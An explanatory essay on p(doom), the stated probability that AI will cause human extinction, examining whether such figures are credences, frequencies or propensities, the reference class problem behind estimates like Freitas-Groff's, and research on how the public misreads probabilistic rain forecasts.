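# Single-event probabilities, reference classes and the public understanding of p(doom)

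## What kind of number p(doom) is

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People usually give it as a percentage, but they differ on what counts as doom and by what date it would occur. The term began as insiders' shorthand. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, largely through a post by Evan Hubinger on the social network X on 8 September. Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude.

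Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned after three years of research on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views. Hubinger's reply, which Axios printed in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), began, "Jacob is correct here — we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low" and said his worry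 was rapid advances and self-improvement.

The sentence with the number in it is more exact than most of its kind. It identifies whose estimate it is ("I personally think"), includes a deadline, and uses "it" to refer to a specific event, the death of all humans. The figure is a minimum, so 11 percent and 60 percent would both fit. The sentence before it uses only "could", a word that someone who puts the chance at one in a million can use honestly. Such vagueness is the usual argument for stating numbers at all. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that one person may say "I'm optimistic" with a p(doom) below 1 percent in mind and another with one below 20 percent. Its example is Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist while she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent.

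### Where the term came from

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in the risks from AI. For more than a decade the term stayed mostly there and among AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, dislikes it. In a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up "AI timelines" at parties, meaning guesses at when advanced AI will arrive. Just as they seemed to listen, he writes, "people invented 'p(doom)' to trade around instead".

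The general press took up the term p(doom) in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. The New York Times wrote about the term that December, and Business Insider, following the Times, presented it as slang and as a score out of 100. Academic writers adopted it as well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, Field (2025) uses it for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI and notes that published figures run from about 99 percent to effectively zero. Scribner (2026) explained p(doom) to Axios readers as a "best guess" at a probability in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the day after Hubinger's post.

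A score and a best guess are different things, and "probability" is itself a word for several.

### Three things that 10 percent can mean

Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, thinks it better to treat each philosophical account of probability as having its own subject matter and mathematics than as an interpretation of one shared thing. This approach is helpful for p(doom) because we can ask which subject a speaker has in mind instead of arguing about the true nature of probability. Three possible subjects matter here.

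If a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, the relative frequency of heads is 0.503. The frequency interpretation defines a probability as a ratio of this kind, the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it could have happened, or as the value the ratio approaches as the cases continue without end. "Ten percent" then describes a collection of cases, a tenth of which go a certain way. Hájek (2002), in *Interpretations of probability*, lists two standing difficulties for this view. The first concerns single cases. If a perfectly balanced coin is tossed once and then melted down, its frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, never one half. The second is that the ratio depends on the collection. One toss belongs to the tosses of that coin, the tosses made by that person and all the tosses made on a Tuesday, and each collection may have a different ratio.

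A single radioactive atom seems to escape the first difficulty. Physicists give it a definite chance of decaying in the next minute, and they take that chance to be about this atom rather than others. If its half-life is T minutes, its chance of decaying within t minutes is 1 − 2^(−t/T), so an atom with a half-life of 6.6 minutes has about a 10 percent chance of decaying in the next minute. This chance is a propensity, a tendency of the physical set-up that would exist even if nobody were watching and there were no other atoms. But people seldom learn the size of a propensity from a single case. Physicists usually learn the half-life by watching an enormous number of atoms of the same kind decay.

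Suppose two companies will meet once, on Thursday, to discuss a merger. An assistant on one side puts the chance of a deal at 10 percent. A lawyer who has seen the other side's draft puts it at 40 percent. Each is reporting a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Neither has counted past meetings or measured this meeting's tendency to produce a deal. The two can disagree without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they know different things.

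Credences are personal, but they must follow rules. The assistant's credence in a deal and her credence in no deal must add up to 1. Credences also translate naturally into bets. AISafety.info uses the example of a sports match, where someone who thinks a team is 20 percent likely to win might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never played each other. In general, a credence of p corresponds to odds of (1 − p) to p against, so 10 percent corresponds to 9 to 1. The assistant should regard as fair a bet that brings her $90 if the companies strike a deal and costs her $10 if they do not, since 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so for extinction the odds only show how strong the belief is.

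The same rules apply to Hubinger's estimate. He put the probability that all humans die within a decade above 10 percent, so he must assign at least as high a probability to all humans dying within a century, and to doom under any wider definition that includes extinction.

### Why p(doom) is a credence

P(doom) is the same kind of number as the probability in the merger meeting example. AISafety.info states that a person who gives a p(doom) of 20 percent is expressing a degree of uncertainty, not claiming that doom has followed in 20 percent of some set of cases or that a formal model yields exactly that figure. Hubinger's "I personally think" marks his number as the same kind.

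No observed frequency could support Hubinger's estimate. The numerator would be the number of past human extinctions, which is zero and would be zero however great the danger had been, since nobody would be left to record one. The denominator would be the number of occasions on which AI of the relevant sort could have killed everyone. That is also zero, because Hubinger's worry is about systems well beyond the existing models, and nobody has built one yet. The fraction is therefore zero over zero, which is undefined. A wider class of cases can give a defined fraction, but its value depends on which cases are included. For example, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post called *AI might kill everyone*, started from the million years or so that a typical mammal species lasts and got a risk of 1 in 100,000 over ten years, which is ten thousand times smaller than Hubinger's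 lower bound.

A propensity is harder to rule out. The world of September 2026 may have had a definite tendency towards catastrophe, as an atom has towards decay, but nobody can rerun the decade or observe similar worlds to measure it. The chance of an AI catastrophe also differs from an atom's chance of decay because it depends on what companies and governments do, partly in response to warnings like Hubinger's. One commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that the usual way of talking makes p(doom) sound like "a quantitative fact of nature, like the Planck constant". According to AISafety.info, the writer Michael Nielsen has criticised people in the AI industry for fatalistically treating the figure as fixed whatever they themselves choose to do.

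A credence can be about a propensity, which makes a stated p(doom) ambiguous. Suppose one researcher thinks the outcome is still open and that the world has a 10 percent tendency towards disaster. A second researcher thinks the outcome depends entirely on how hard alignment is: if it is hard, everyone dies, and if it is easy, everyone lives. She is 10 percent sure that it is hard, so her overall credence in doom is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Both will say "10 percent" when someone asks for their p(doom), and a listener cannot tell from the number alone whether the speaker thinks the outcome is still open or already determined by a fact that nobody has yet discovered.

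The clearest sign that these figures are states of opinion is that Hinton has given two at once. In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, he put his own independent impression above 50 percent, and his view after allowing for what other people think at 10 to 20 percent. Other people's opinions can change a credence, but not how often something has happened. In August 2026, as Scribner reports, Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and giving a gut feeling. Scribner adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, which is right if "the odds" means a frequency or a measured propensity. But a gut feeling with a number attached is still a credence, and Hinton's remark is best read as a comment on how little evidence supports it.

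### Single events, reference classes and calibration

A single-event probability is a probability stated for one particular event without naming a class of cases, such as "there is a 10 percent chance of a deal on Thursday." The statement "a tenth of merger talks end in a deal" doesn't qualify because it describes a class. The term refers only to the form of the statement, so a single-event probability can be a propensity, like the chance that a given atom will decay in the next minute, or a credence, like Hubinger's figure.

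A reference class is the set of cases that a probability is a proportion of. In the coin example, it was the 1,000 tosses. A single-event probability doesn't come with a reference class, and if the number is a credence, the speaker may not have had one in mind. Listeners can still ask "10 percent of what?" and may supply their own answer. Forecasters also struggle to choose a class, because many kinds of past event are a little like an AI catastrophe but none is a close match.

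Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen, over many forecasts. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster, one of the people with the best records at predicting world events, who puts a ceasefire at 17 percent. The figure is useful because the same person has said 17 percent about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17 percent of them happened. The frequency here is the share of those forecasts that came true, and the reference class is everything the forecaster has put at 17 percent, including ceasefires and elections. A single forecast therefore cannot be well or badly calibrated. Cosmos Institute also argues that no comparable predictions exist for p(doom), and that a good record on elections is no evidence at all about the quality of a number for an unprecedented event. That may be too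 strong, since a terrible record on elections would surely count against a forecaster, but Hubinger's 10 percent does lack the record of comparable predictions that supports the superforecaster's 17 percent.

What a number means is separate from what could justify it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, identify three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: inductive, deductive and subjective. These correspond roughly to citing past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They object to using such estimates in public policy, but not to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity. Accepting that p(doom) is a credence does not commit anyone to agreeing or disagreeing with them about policy.

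### What the number means and what people take it to mean

Two questions about p(doom) are easy to confuse. The first is what the number means, including what a speaker like Hubinger commits himself to by stating it, which reference class (if any) could support it, and whether a forecast of an event that can happen only once can be right or wrong. Philosophers and forecasters argue about these issues, and an opinion poll would not settle them. The second is how people interpret the number when they read it in a headline. Answering that requires experiments. Even a clear definition of credence would not answer it, because most readers have never seen the definition.

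The campaign group PauseAI publishes a list that ranks the p(doom) figures of well-known people alongside the risks of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and a shark attack. The list puts different kinds of number in one column. The yearly shark risk comes from counting attacks, and the revolver risk from the number of chambers, but the entry for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is his personal belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a risk that almost nobody would accept from a plane or a drug. Some news outlets also changed Hubinger's "I personally think" to "there is".

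Axios may well be right about how outsiders hear the number, but that is a journalist's observation, not an experimental finding. Researchers have hardly tested how the public interprets p(doom). They have spent decades testing how people interpret the chance of rain, and many years on election forecasts, so most of the evidence on the second question comes from events that are more familiar than extinction and, unlike it, recur.

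## Which class of cases an AI catastrophe belongs to

Anyone who wants to base p(doom) on past cases must first decide which cases count. Life insurers have the same difficulty. Suppose an insurer wants the chance that John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. A table for Englishmen of 50 gives one figure and a table for people with tuberculosis gives another, and Smith belongs in both. The English logician John Venn wrote about this problem in 1866. It was called the problem of the reference class by 1949, when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed it.

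Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give an exact statement. Let e be the single case, F the outcome, and S₁ and S₂ two classes that both contain e. The problem arises when neither class lies wholly inside the other and F has a different frequency in each:

Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

The condition about one class lying inside the other matters because, in such cases, the obvious rule is to use the narrower class. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule does not determine which class to use when two classes merely overlap.

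Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a rodeo that most people entered without paying. Say that 20 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 2 percent if we treat him as a spectator, 90 percent if we treat him as a scout and 67 percent if we treat him as a Canadian. (The original example has only 10 payers, which accidentally implies that Alfred paid, because nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make 11 people unless he is in both groups.) The narrowest class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred, and whether he paid is what we wanted to know. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that a class narrowed to a single member is no longer general, and so can't serve as a reference class.

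### Whether credences escape

P(doom) is a credence, which can be stated without naming a reference class. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that credences still face the reference class problem, contrary to the common belief that it troubles only people who define probability as relative frequency.

On a permissive account of credence, a person's credences need only fit together. This avoids the reference class problem because the account uses no reference class. But someone who puts doom at 0.001 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent can both meet that requirement, whatever the evidence. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. They leave unclear why a probability should guide anyone's actions.

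On a stricter account, credences must fit the evidence. If the evidence is how often similar things have happened, someone must decide which things count as similar, so the reference class problem returns. An insurer whose credence about Smith must match a mortality table still has to choose the table. Hájek finds versions of the same problem in other accounts of probability. A propensity, for instance, belongs to a type of physical set-up, and someone has to specify the type.

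Hájek separates two questions. The metaphysical question is what the probability is that Smith reaches 61. Hájek thinks this dissolves once we accept that every probability is a probability given something. There is one chance given that Smith is English, another given that he is consumptive, and no further fact about which is *the* chance. The epistemological question is which of these the insurer should use to set the premium, and Hájek concedes that this one remains. Similarly, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent may be his credence given everything he knows, but that does not settle how much weight each thing he knows should have.

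Jonathan Fuller argues that doctors should treat the probabilities they give individual patients as credences, because this avoids some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the difficulty, since a doctor must still decide which objective considerations to use. That reply seems right, and it applies Hájek's point to medicine.

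Frequentists can decline to give an AI catastrophe a probability at all. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, holds that probability has a numerical definition only for events that people could repeat under similar conditions, with frequencies that stabilize as the trials go on. He rejects Hájek's complaint that frequentists go beyond experience when they appeal to an endless series of trials, because countless experiments show frequencies stabilizing. For everyday questions, such as whether a particular person will do something, Vervoort prefers the word "likelihood". A forecaster who used that word for AI extinction would still have to choose a number.

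Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, thinks the reference class problem is not really a problem. In his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which combines a choice of which features of the situation to consider with a rule that turns those features into a number. Even the one-in-six chance for a die depends on a decision to consider its symmetry and ignore how the player throws it. He adds that conditioning on a reference class, as Hájek proposes, does not fix a number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for consumptive Englishmen of 50. Since he holds that no probability is the true one, he thinks people should pick whichever method is likely to be calibrated on the events they care about. This advice is much more useful to an insurer with thousands of customers than to someone forecasting an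 event that will happen at most once.

One can also reply that evidence need not consist of frequencies. Nobody estimates the danger from a large asteroid by counting past human extinctions. Astronomers count impacts and use physics and biology to work out what a large one would do. Someone might likewise reason about AI from how developers train it. But, as Roth and Tolbert point out, a theory becomes trustworthy by correctly predicting cases that people can check, and there are no such cases yet for the theory of how a superhuman AI would behave. Hájek's dilemma is therefore strongest when someone offers a p(doom) as a reason for other people to act. She will act on her own credence whatever its basis, but others can ask about that basis before relying on it.

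### The candidate classes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, whereas a car insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff accepted that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area, would be unprecedented. But he thought its arrival belonged at least loosely to several classes of events with known or bounded frequencies.

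New technology is the class that comes to mind first. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* observes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe on the scale it considers, so the mere presence of a technology can't raise the risk far above the historical rate. The frequency of extinction in this class is zero, but zero is a poor estimate of the probability, since surviving ten inventions does not prove that the eleventh is safe. Freitas-Groff used a standard correction called a Jeffreys prior, which gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless cases. From a list of historic inventions, he picked those that an observer might have feared would end humanity. Sorting these inventions into distinct kinds gave a risk of 4.5 percent over the first ten years (n = 10), while counting them one by one gave 0.5 percent (n = 91).

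These numbers also depend heavily on the prior, as Freitas-Groff says, because nobody has observed a human extinction. Ten harmless cases rule out very little. If each kind of invention had carried a 37 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving all ten (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). People who worry about AI also object to the class itself, because inventions like the steam engine don't pursue goals.

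Past extinctions can support both very low and very high estimates. The lifespan of a typical mammal species implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade, the figure a commenter set against Hubinger's. That class covers extinctions from every cause, while a narrower one contains only species that met a more capable newcomer, usually humans. Half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, according to a study that Freitas-Groff cites. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the rate is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average per great ape species is about 6 percent. Averaged across the 450 or so primate species, it is 0.1 percent.

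Freitas-Groff gave this class more weight than any other. He reasoned that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general, so their predictions should also be correct for intelligent animals. One objection is that the newcomers killed by disease, hunting and over-harvesting, which may have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff answers that these are all ways a species expands without regard to its neighbours. Another objection is that humans design AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. A reader of the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* objected from the opposite side, arguing that AGI would be unprecedented because it could threaten all carbon-based life.

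Another possible reference class is the displacement of one human group by another, but the probability it suggests depends heavily on the definition of doom. A people can lose its land, government and language while its descendants live on. Freitas-Groff considered using a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear, but left it out because much of the loss is assimilation, which is unlike extinction. If p(doom) includes permanent loss of control, the history of displacement would be highly relevant and would suggest a high probability. Including the Neanderthals and the other human species that no longer exist would give a rate near 100 percent, though *Homo sapiens* interbred with Neanderthals, and climate change may have caused most of those disappearances.

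The sceptics' favourite class is failed predictions of doom, since people have announced the end of the world many times and it has never come. *Memetic Judo #1* replies that "you can only go extinct once". The list of failures therefore has the same flaw as the count of past human extinctions, because it would look the same however great the danger had been. This reply is correct about extinction, but it is weaker about the people who predict it, because they often forecast lesser disasters too, such as famines or wars, which survivors could have observed. Defenders of AI warnings also want a narrower class. They say that highly cited scientists did not warn that railways would kill everyone, so predictions about trains and AI should not share a list.

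### From several classes to one number

A forecaster who can't choose between classes may combine them. Freitas-Groff did this in his survey, which won a second prize in the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's contest on views about AI. He started with equal weights, then lowered them for estimates that largely repeated one another and raised them for classes he thought had a strong intuitive case. He gave the second-largest weight to known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. His results for extinction within 50 years were as follows.

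| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Existing AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious product defects | near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
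| All classes, weighted | | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

One entry must be a mistake, since the geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the highest estimate used to calculate it. Freitas-Groff calls the whole exercise rough, and calls this class uninformative about extinction because so few incidents have involved AI killing anyone. The bottom row matters more, because its two means differ by a factor of more than 100 despite using the same data and weights.

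An invented example shows why. Suppose three classes give 0.01, 1 and 30 percent. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three:

(0.01 + 1 + 30) / 3 ≈ 10.3 percent

The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(0.01 × 1 × 30)^(1/3) ≈ 0.7 percent

Freitas-Groff averaged odds instead of probabilities when he took geometric means, which changes the second answer only slightly, to about 0.75 percent.

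The arithmetic mean is right for a person who thinks that exactly one class is correct and gives each a one-third chance of being it. Her credence in doom is then a third of the sum of the three figures, and almost all of it comes from the 30 percent class. The geometric mean suits a person who thinks that all three figures are distorted estimates of one underlying risk, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Small figures affect the geometric mean much more. If the lowest class gave 0.0001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the arithmetic mean would stay at 10.3 percent and the geometric mean would fall to about 0.14 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

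Near-duplicate classes also change the average. If the forecaster in the example adds a fourth class that is almost the same as the third and also gives 30 percent, the arithmetic mean rises to 15.3 percent and the geometric mean to 1.7 percent. Someone has to judge whether extinct species and extinct genera of large animals are one piece of evidence or two.

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined his classes, with means from about 0.03 to 4 percent. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other with the class it prefers. He found the objection informative but didn't think it invalidated the exercise. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low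 number. He also cited research in which the best forecasters start from a base rate (the frequency in some reference class) and then adjust. He offered his own figures as a starting point and encouraged readers to adjust them.

The survey is now dated, since its class of existing AI systems describes machines far weaker than those of 2026. Later estimates fall within its range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version with data up to March 2026, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It puts AI's share of the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate at about 10 percentage points. This agreement is weak support for the survey's range, because the top is about 1,700 times the bottom and a range that wide would contain most serious estimates.

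### What many forecasts can fix

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when there are many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two computer models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks of discharge. Both have matched the return rates in every group the hospital has checked, but for a certain 1,000 patients the first model gives an average chance of 10 percent and the second gives 30. Those 1,000 patients are a reference class that nobody had thought to check. If the hospital waits and finds that 240 of them return, the first model was 14 points too low and the second was 6 points too high.

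The hospital corrects the models and looks for another large group on which they disagree. At least one model must be wrong about that group on average, because their average predictions are far apart and the true frequency can't be close to both. Each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error. That error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and by then the models agree about almost everyone. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, for two fairly accurate models, roughly 34,000 records would bring the predictions within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

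The method works on groups, but it can't establish that a particular patient's chance was really 24 percent. Human extinction from AI is a single case that will either happen or not. If one researcher puts its probability at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, they can't settle the disagreement by counting how often it happened.

Gathering more forecasts of a single event does not make them easier to check, because there is still only one outcome to check them against. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 language models about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement may reflect the models' training on similar texts, and it can't show that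 10 percent is accurate.

Höltgen's definition of calibration makes the contrast exact. A set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Here each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A hundred forecasts of 10 percent are calibrated if ten of the events happen. With a single forecast the equation becomes p = y, so only a forecast of 0 or 1 can be calibrated. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for on a set as small as a few very grave decisions, such as the choice of a treatment for breast cancer. Whether this makes a single forecast of 10 percent meaningless is a separate dispute.

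He does think that a good record gives some reason to trust the next forecast. If a forecaster's probabilities were off by an average of 20 points across a large population of questions, the chance that a random sample of 500 would show an average error below 5 points is less than 0.4 percent. So a good score on 500 questions is strong evidence about the rest of that population. The calculation assumes that the new question comes from the same population as the old ones. That assumption is in doubt when a forecaster with a fine record on elections and ceasefires gives a p(doom). The reference class problem now applies to forecasts rather than events, because she and her audience must decide which of her past forecasts this one resembles.

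### The forecaster's problem and the listener's

Forecasters have too many reference classes and no agreed way to choose among them. A listener who hears "10 percent" isn't told which class, if any, the number came from.

Suppose three researchers each give a figure of 10 percent. The first took the arithmetic mean of the three invented classes above. The second never thought about classes and reported how worried she feels after ten years in the field. The third copied the median of a survey. A listener who knew this could ask the first why he didn't use the geometric mean, which would have cut his figure to less than a tenth of its size, and ask the third who took part in the survey. From the percentage alone, the listener couldn't tell which question to ask.

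She also has no standard method for calculating p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the practice as making up a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear Hubinger's figure and assume it is an expert estimate. Like Axios, he offers no experimental evidence for this.

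Disclosing a reference class doesn't settle whether it was the right one to use. A life insurer may struggle to choose a mortality table for John Smith and then name the table on his quotation. Smith then knows which table was used, but the choice is as debatable as before. A forecaster of AI extinction can likewise say which cases she started from and how far she moved away from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for this kind of disclosure when it says that a single extinction probability can be informative if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Often, though, people who state a p(doom) have not used any reference class.

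## What people hear in forecasts of rain and of elections

"There is a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is a single-event probability, like a stated p(doom). The US National Weather Service has included such probabilities in its public forecasts since 1965. None of the experiments on how people interpret these forecasts mentioned AI, so any conclusion about p(doom) drawn from them is an inference.

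### Thirty percent of what?

In the 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages because they thought the public misunderstood them. To find out what exactly people misunderstood, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, gave a questionnaire to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper. One question asked what a 30 percent forecast means and offered four answers:

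- It will rain during 30 percent of the forecast period.
- At any one particular point in the area, such as your house, there is a 30 percent chance of rain.
- There is a 30 percent chance that it will rain somewhere in the area.
- If it rains, it will rain on 30 percent of the area.

The official answer is the chance at a particular point, and 39 percent chose it. Another 56 percent chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and only four people picked either of the other answers. Replacing the number with the words "precipitation is likely today" did not help, as just 28 percent then chose the answer about a particular point.

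Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understand the percentages themselves, but part of their evidence is weak. Ninety percent answered correctly when asked about an 80 percent forecast, but for half of the group the correct answer was "There is an 80% chance of precipitation", which only repeats the forecast. A harder question gave better evidence. Sixty-five percent recognised that a 20 percent chance means odds of 8 to 2 against, and another 21 percent chose the nearly correct answer that it would rain on exactly two of 10 such occasions.

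For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities which reading of that forecast was the most appropriate and which the least. The choices were that it will rain tomorrow "in 30% of the region", "for 30% of the time", or "on 30% of the days like tomorrow". The researchers counted the reading about days as correct, meaning that at least a trace of rain follows in 3 out of 10 cases when the weather is as it is today. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, and about a quarter chose the reading about time. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third chose the reading about days, and the reading about time was the most popular. People in all four European cities also most often picked the reading about days as the least appropriate, and one respondent in Milan called a percentage of days "most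 absurd".

People could also explain the forecast in their own words. Most simply repeated it, for instance as a 3 in 10 chance, but several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that if you looked up and saw 100 clouds, 30 would be black. A young woman in Athens came much closer to the official meaning when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

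Gigerenzer and colleagues had expected people to do better the longer their country had used such forecasts. New York, where the forecasts began in 1965, fitted this prediction, but the other cities did not. Amsterdam had had the forecasts since 1975, while the mass media in Athens did not use them at all. Across the whole sample, people who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose days. The correlation was 0.2, so exposure accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers (0.2² = 0.04) and evidently taught people very little about what the forecasts mean.

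### How a possibility becomes a certainty

Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for about seven hours of the day, or over 300 square kilometres of a 1,000-square-kilometre region, believes that it will definitely rain and wonders only when or where. But the forecaster thinks a dry day is more likely than not. Someone who thinks the forecast means that seven meteorologists in ten expect no rain is mistaking one forecaster's uncertainty for disagreement among experts.

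*Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2018) describes a farmer who hears of a 20 percent chance of rain, thinks rain is certain, postpones the harvest and loses part of the crop. For smaller decisions the mistake may hardly matter. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an errand lasting about an hour. The average was 55.9 percent among those who chose the days interpretation of the forecast, 53.5 percent for time and 50.6 percent for region. This order is consistent with some people thinking rain was certain, but the differences are small. That makes sense, because if it rains for 30 percent of the day, someone who takes a short walk at a random time still has roughly a 30 percent chance of getting wet. The misreading matters for plans that one shower can spoil, such as a harvest or an outdoor wedding.

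Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues ran three experiments with more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest. The university summarised the experiments in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). In the first, each student saw a forecast with a picture of the chance of rain, such as a cloud, a pie chart or a bar graph, and was asked how long the rain would last and what share of the region would get it. The correct answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", but only 43 percent of the students gave it both times. Those who answered incorrectly were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella, as though the forecast were simply for rain.

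Joslyn thinks people make this mistake because reasoning about uncertainty takes effort. Someone deciding what to wear has to consider both a wet day and a dry day, how likely each is and what would follow from it. Picking one outcome and treating it as certain is easier, and people may do this without noticing.

The third experiment tested ways to reduce these mistakes. Some students saw the usual forecast, some saw it with a pie chart, and some saw the chance of rain followed by the chance of no rain. This time 52 percent of all the students knew that the forecast did not indicate how long or over what area it would rain, and the odds of a mistake were significantly lower among those who also saw the chance of no rain. The added words contain no new information, since a 20 percent chance of rain implies an 80 percent chance of no rain, but they explicitly mention that the day may be dry,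 a possibility that the readings about time and region leave out.

### The event or the class

Gigerenzer and colleagues agree with Murphy and colleagues that the percentage is not the problem, since most people in both studies could restate it correctly. The two teams disagree about what the forecast leaves out.

Murphy and colleagues blame misunderstandings of rain forecasts on event ambiguity, or uncertainty about what must happen, where and by when, for a forecast to come true. Their respondents knew what a 30 percent chance was but didn't know whether it was a chance of rain on their own house or anywhere in the area. The researchers wanted the Weather Service to teach the public which events its forecasts were about.

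Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the missing reference class. If a forecaster does not name a set of cases, listeners supply one, such as the hours of the day, the square kilometres of the region or the meteorologists. They compare this to the case of a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five in ten patients would have a problem, but many of the patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters. Nobody noticed the misunderstanding because the sentence made sense under both readings.

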